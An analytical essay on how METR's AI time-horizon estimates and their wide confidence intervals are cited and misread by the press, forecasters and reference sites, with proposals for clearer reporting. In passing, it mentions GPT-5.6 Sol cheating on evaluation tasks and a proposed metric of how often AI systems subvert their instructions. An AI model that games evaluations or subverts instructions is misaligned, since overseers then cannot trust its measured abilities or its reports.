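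## How do evaluators, developers, journalists and forecasters cite the figures?

METR's announcements usually state the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR put the success rate, the estimate and both limits of the 95% interval in a single sentence. Other people can leave out much of this when they repeat the figure. Opus 4.6 is a useful example because METR published an estimate for it in February 2026 and corrected it eleven days later. The cases below show what can go wrong, but not how often.

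### The path of the Opus 4.6 estimate

On 20 February, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. AIgazine reported the success rate, the estimate and both limits, but said the range captures "just how variable sustained AI work can be depending on task complexity". This misreads the interval as a range of tasks. Readers could easily conclude that Opus 4.6 manages 6-hour tasks when they are complicated and 98-hour tasks when they are simple.

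Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from 25 February, explains the 50% success rate well but gives neither the horizon nor the interval's limits. It says that the AI fails as often as it succeeds and that a business relying on it wouldn't last long. It also quotes METR's Joel Becker, who said "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there" and that the interval's width reflects real uncertainty. The report correctly attributes much of that uncertainty to a shortage of hard enough tasks.

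The article goes too far when it says that AI progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". At the pace METR found for models since 2023, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to about 8 hours in the two and a half months before Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6's interval of 6 to 98 hours includes 8 hours, so a slowdown was possible, but a reader who had seen the limits could have noticed that most of the interval was well above that.

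On 3 March, METR corrected its fitting mistake, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. METR noted in its update log that the mistake had affected its measurements, but didn't list the old and new values, so people who have read the log may still believe AIgazine's figure of 14.5 hours. In June, METR estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who compared this with 14.5 hours would think that the model was 22% behind Opus 4.6, when the gap between the current estimates is 6%. The intervals are too wide for either gap to mean much.

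Cotra used the corrected estimate and interval two days after the correction, and Lee (2026) used them in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In a list of models, Lee says that Opus 4.6 can complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but gives no success rate there. Lee then points out that hovering over the model's dot on METR's chart shows an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee sensibly concludes that the new model is better than earlier ones, but that it's hard to say how much better, and that the apparent acceleration of recent months might be a statistical artefact.

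Later in the article, Becker gives the Opus 4.6 estimate as 14.5 hours, and Lee doesn't explain there why this differs from 12 hours. Each number was right when the person citing it learned it, but a reader can't tell that.

A large online encyclopedia has a table of METR's results in its article on the organisation. The table improves on the press coverage by separating TH1 from TH1.1, giving both the 50% and 80% horizons, and listing the corrected values for Opus 4.6. But it gives those values as 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes, with no intervals, which makes them look more precise than they are.

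The same table lists 11 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves out that METR did not consider this estimate robust and got far higher ones under other rules for scoring cheating. Without that information, the number is misleading because it looks as reliable as the others in the table.

Epoch AI's data page *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis and describes the method accurately. But higher up, the page says that a model's duration depends on "the longest task that the model can complete", which is a different quantity. By that rule, one lucky success on a 30-hour task would give a model a 30-hour horizon, however often it failed at eight-hour tasks. The page's text doesn't mention the intervals, the suite version or the March correction.

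The table compares what each source gives alongside its figure for Opus 4.6.

| Source | Horizon | 95% interval | Success rate | Suite version | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIgazine | about 14.5 h | 6 to nearly 98 h | 50% | no | too early |
| Coast FM (Sky News) | none | "extremely large", no limits | 50% | no | too early |
| Cotra | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 50% | no | corrected figure |
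| Lee | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | no | no | old and new figures, unexplained |
| Online encyclopedia | 11 h 59 min | no | 50% | yes | corrected figure |
| Epoch AI (page text) | none | no | 50% | no | no |

Developers often can't cite METR's estimate when they launch a model, because METR publishes it later. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks before METR published its first estimate for the model. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. If METR tests a model before release, the developer can report the result, as OpenAI did in its GPT-5 system card, which gave the estimate and both limits of its confidence interval.

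### How the press covered the chart

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends an MIT Technology Review article, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, as a "particularly nuanced" account of what a time horizon is and how people misunderstand it. The article appeared on 5 February, two weeks before the first estimate for Opus 4.6.

MIT Technology Review returned to the subject on 20 November, when METR published its results on TH2's longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, the article said that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex. The article's central question was how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The intervals do not measure this, and it matters at least as much as their width.

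Press reports on the pace of progress left out some context. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a second summary of the article, says the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. Sky News had given roughly seven months in February. Both figures have a basis in METR's work, but seven months is the long-run pace since 2019, while four months is close to the pace since 2023. Over two years, task lengths would grow about 11 times at the seven-month pace and 64 times at the four-month pace. A reader who doesn't know which period a doubling time covers can therefore misjudge two-year growth by a factor of about six.

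The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leaves out the success rate. The article cites The Information, a technology news site, for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the headline is based on the figure of up to 27 hours from Kinniment and colleagues, it rounds that figure up by almost half and doesn't mention that the model fails about half the tasks of that length. "Can finish about half of the 27-hour software tasks in METR's tests" would be much more accurate.

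The Decoder kept its headline on Opus 4.5 short and careful, writing that the model could tackle "some" tasks lasting nearly five hours. The article also gave the much shorter 80% horizon and METR's warning that the upper limit was probably noise.

### The error bar that ran off the chart

Many people see METR's chart only as a static image. Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it on X "to death". A screenshot leaves out the confidence limits that appear when a reader hovers over a dot, so it shows only the uncertainty that METR draws on the chart.

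In April 2026, critics complained that the upper error bar for Opus 4.6 ran past the top of METR's chart, so readers couldn't see that the model might be far ahead of the trend.

The upper limit, which the chart cut off, was 5.5 times the estimate, or about two and a half doublings. That is ten to eleven months of progress at the pace since 2023. On the chart's logarithmic scale, the upper half of the bar should be about twice as long as the lower half. Cutting off the bar hides this imbalance, which is the clearest visual sign that the suite has too few hard tasks.

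A METR employee agreed that the intervals were large, but replied that the differences between models were generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The difference is probably significant between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but not between models as close as GPT-5 and Grok 4. The employee thought the real solution was probably to present the uncertainty better, and agreed that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately. About four weeks after the complaint, METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

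The warning addresses the more serious problem, that the suite is too easy. But the cropped bar is a separate fault, and METR could fix it without new data by extending the axis or ending the bar in an arrow labeled "66 h".

### When an estimate enters an argument

Forecasters and researchers use time horizons as premises, so it's worth checking whether their conclusions still hold at the other end of the interval.

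In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A March post calls this forecast too low, gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and warns that the benchmark is nearly saturated. As evidence that depends less on the fitted curve, it cites the model's results on the longest individual tasks and reports of AI agents completing large, precisely specified projects such as a web browser or a compiler.

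The interval supports Cotra's view that 24 hours was too low. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow about fivefold in ten months. The next table shows the estimate for Opus 4.6 and both limits of its interval after that growth.

| Horizon in February | Horizon ten months later |
|---|---|
| 5.3 h (lower limit) | about 27 h |
| 12 h (estimate) | about 60 h |
| 66 h (upper limit) | about 330 h |

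Even the lower limit leads to a horizon slightly above 24 hours. Cotra also guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of tasks in METR's suite. The interval gives much less support to this guess. To reach 100 hours, the horizon would need to have been at least 20 hours in February, or to double faster than every 131 days. Starting from 12 hours, it would have to double about every 100 days.

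METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's original median than to 100 hours. The comparison is rough because TH2 contains different and harder tasks, but it is a reason to be careful about revising a forecast heavily based on a single model, even after reading the interval correctly.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) states in a footnote that the most advanced model at the time had an 80% success rate on tasks that take expert human programmers 1 hour and 10 minutes. The footnote gives no interval, suite version or model name, but the figure matches METR's corrected 80% horizon for Opus 4.6.

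Chan and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks can't tell us how far AI has automated AI research, or whether oversight is keeping up. They propose 14 other metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. An interval would not have changed their conclusion, which holds whether the 80% horizon is 40 minutes or two hours. If anything, more uncertainty about the benchmark would strengthen the case for other kinds of data.

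Calling a model "the most advanced" is harder to justify. In April, METR published an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. Yet Gemini's 50% horizon was less than 6 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. The ranking depends on the success rate, and the slopes of the two curves are too uncertain to establish which model is more advanced.

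### Naam's ratios

The estimates are much more central to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). It compares task lengths based on METR's chart with task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the METR-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam's METR-based projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

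The METR-based figures in these ratios are projections, not measurements by METR. They are time horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that combines many benchmarks.

To see whether uncertainty about METR's measurements could explain the gap, suppose that sampling moves an 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a shared error in the human times moves it by another 2.3, and the choice of curve moves it by 2. If these errors are independent, together they amount to a factor of about 4:

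exp(√((log 2.3)² + (log 2.3)² + (log 2)²)) ≈ 3.9

The ratio of 33 could then be from about 8 to 130. Even if all three errors were at their full size and in the same direction, the METR-based figure would still be three times OpenAI's. An interval would have shown that "33 times" is very rough, but it would not have changed the conclusion that models handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI than the projection implies. Naam discusses the effect of uncertainties in an appendix, but the main charts' captions give only the ratios.

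A bigger weakness of the ratio of 133 is that its 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, while METR's November result of up to 27 hours is a 50% horizon. With a slope between 0.6 and 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only about 2.7 to 6.8 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The slopes come from earlier models and may not fit the TH2 results, but the comparison suggests that most of the ratio of 133 comes from the projection rather than from METR's measurements.

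No confidence interval accounts for the difference between METR's self-contained tasks and research inside a company. METR says on its chart page that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 8 hours of a professional's normal work. Naam's ratios are a useful estimate of how much this difference matters, and a good reason not to extrapolate from the chart to the automation of research. They don't show that the chart is wrong about the tasks METR measured.

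The 80% success rate also makes the comparison sensitive to impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam answers in an addendum. If a quarter of the requests inside a company are impossible, perhaps because they lack necessary information, every model's 80% horizon on that work is zero. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, so the horizons on its suite and on the company's work could differ a great deal for this reason alone.

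### What readers make of an interval

Printing the interval more often would help, but experiments show that even trained readers misuse it.

In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia and colleagues (2005) showed two averages with error bars on a website to 473 researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medical journals. They asked each participant to move one average until the difference seemed just statistically significant. Many had serious misconceptions. With 95% intervals, a common mistake was to move the averages apart until the bars no longer overlapped, which is further than necessary. Participants also failed to appreciate that it matters whether the two averages come from the same subjects. METR tests all its models on the same tasks, so anyone who compares the bars on its chart is likely to make both mistakes.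 Giving the ratio of two horizons with its own interval avoids them.

*Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, by Hoekstra and colleagues (2014), tested how people interpret a confidence interval stated in text. In the study, 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology, read a fictitious 95% interval and six statements about what it meant. All six statements were false, but both groups accepted more than three of them on average. The researchers did hardly any better than the students, who had not yet been taught statistical inference. Researchers who reported more experience with statistics did no better than the others.

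One of the false statements was that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the interval. For time horizons, this mistake often does little harm. AIgazine's mistake is worse because it presents uncertainty about a measurement as a description of how the model behaves. The study didn't test for that mistake, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. But its results suggest that adding "95% CI" after a number will not prevent it. A short explanation such as "METR can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 5 hours or to 66" probably would.

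*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in the numbers and in their source, which is relevant to a journalist who worries that such a wide range would make readers distrust the whole measurement. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty expressed as a numerical range, in words, or not at all. They noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

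This result favours giving the numbers, as AIgazine did, over Sky News's "extremely large range". It may not fully apply to time horizons, because readers could react differently to an interval whose top is twelve times its bottom. Still, it would be reasonable for them to trust a 12-hour estimate less after learning that the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Better ways to report a horizon

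When a suite is too easy to set a meaningful upper limit, the clearest wording is "at least". The online encyclopedia lists the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "likely at least 16 hours". A careful report on Opus 4.6 could say that its 50% horizon on TH1.1 is probably more than 5 hours, that the best estimate is about 12, and that the suite can't rule out a much higher figure. The best estimate should be included because "at least 5 hours" is easy to misremember as "5 hours", and nobody can fit a trend line through lower bounds alone.

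An interval with about 68% coverage should appear only next to the usual 95% interval, with both labelled. For Opus 4.6, the narrower interval would run from roughly 8 to 29 hours, if each side follows a normal curve on the logarithmic scale. It gives a better idea of where the horizon probably is, but about one such interval in three misses the true value, and readers would inevitably compare it with 95% intervals for other models.

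Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. A newspaper reader can understand this without knowing any statistics, but it understates the total uncertainty, since many tasks could have been different.

#### Plot the whole success curve

Most people who read about a time horizon want to know how likely an AI is to succeed at a job of a certain length, which they can read directly from the success curve. The table shows the chance of success for Opus 4.6 on three curves, one through the published estimate and one through each limit of the interval. For simplicity, all three have the same 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

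| Human time | 50% horizon of 5.3 h | 50% horizon of 12 h | 50% horizon of 66 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 56% | 66% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| 30 hours | 17% | 37% | 57% |

The upper limit of the horizon is twelve times the lower one, but the same uncertainty gives a chance of success on an 8-hour task that ranges only from 41% to 67%. The percentages are easier to use and don't require extending the curve beyond the longest task. A real chart would need somewhat wider ranges, because the success rate on one-hour tasks is uncertain too.

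METR's page shows a success curve for each agent. Each task appears as a dot, coloured by the agent's success rate, so readers can see how few long tasks there are. The curves have no confidence intervals, but METR could add them as a shaded band from the bootstrap, since it has already done the necessary curve fits.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with two other charts. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AIs against the time it takes humans, which reveals where longer tasks are not much harder. The other shows each AI's chance of success at a series of fixed task lengths. Readers can still find an AI's 50% horizon on this second chart, at the task length where its point lies on the 50% line. They can also easily see when two AIs with very different horizons have similar chances of success at every length, which is not obvious from a chart of horizons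 alone.

#### Mark the unreliable range

METR's 16-hour warning is good practice, but a screenshot of a chart can easily leave out a warning in the surrounding text. METR could shade the area of the chart above 16 hours and print the warning there. Estimates in that area could have open circles instead of solid dots. For Opus 4.6, the dot at 12 hours would be outside the shading and most of the upper error bar would be inside it, which would fairly show what the suite can measure.

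The boundary would have to change with the suite, so the chart should also show the suite version and should not plot results from two suites as one unlabelled series.

#### Show the results under other assumptions

A wider interval is a poor way to express doubts about the method, because readers can't see where the extra width comes from. A few alternative estimates are more informative. This table uses results from METR's March analysis of Opus 4.6.

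| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes passes | 9 h | over 2 h |

These are point estimates, and each would need its own interval. The last row tests how much easy failures matter and is not a serious estimate of ability. Still, the table shows that 12 hours is at the high end of these alternatives and that changing the curve can move the two horizons in opposite directions, which readers couldn't learn from "12 hours (5.3 to 66)" alone.

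The choice of rows matters because a critic could fill such a table with assumptions that all lower the estimate. Accounting for people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 15 to 18 hours. Evaluators could reduce the temptation to pick convenient rows by fixing the list before testing a model and using it every time.

METR published a table of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, with its three rules for scoring cheating. Anyone who copies only the first row, as the online encyclopedia did, leaves out the most important information. For a model like that, METR could print "no reliable estimate" in place of the headline estimate.
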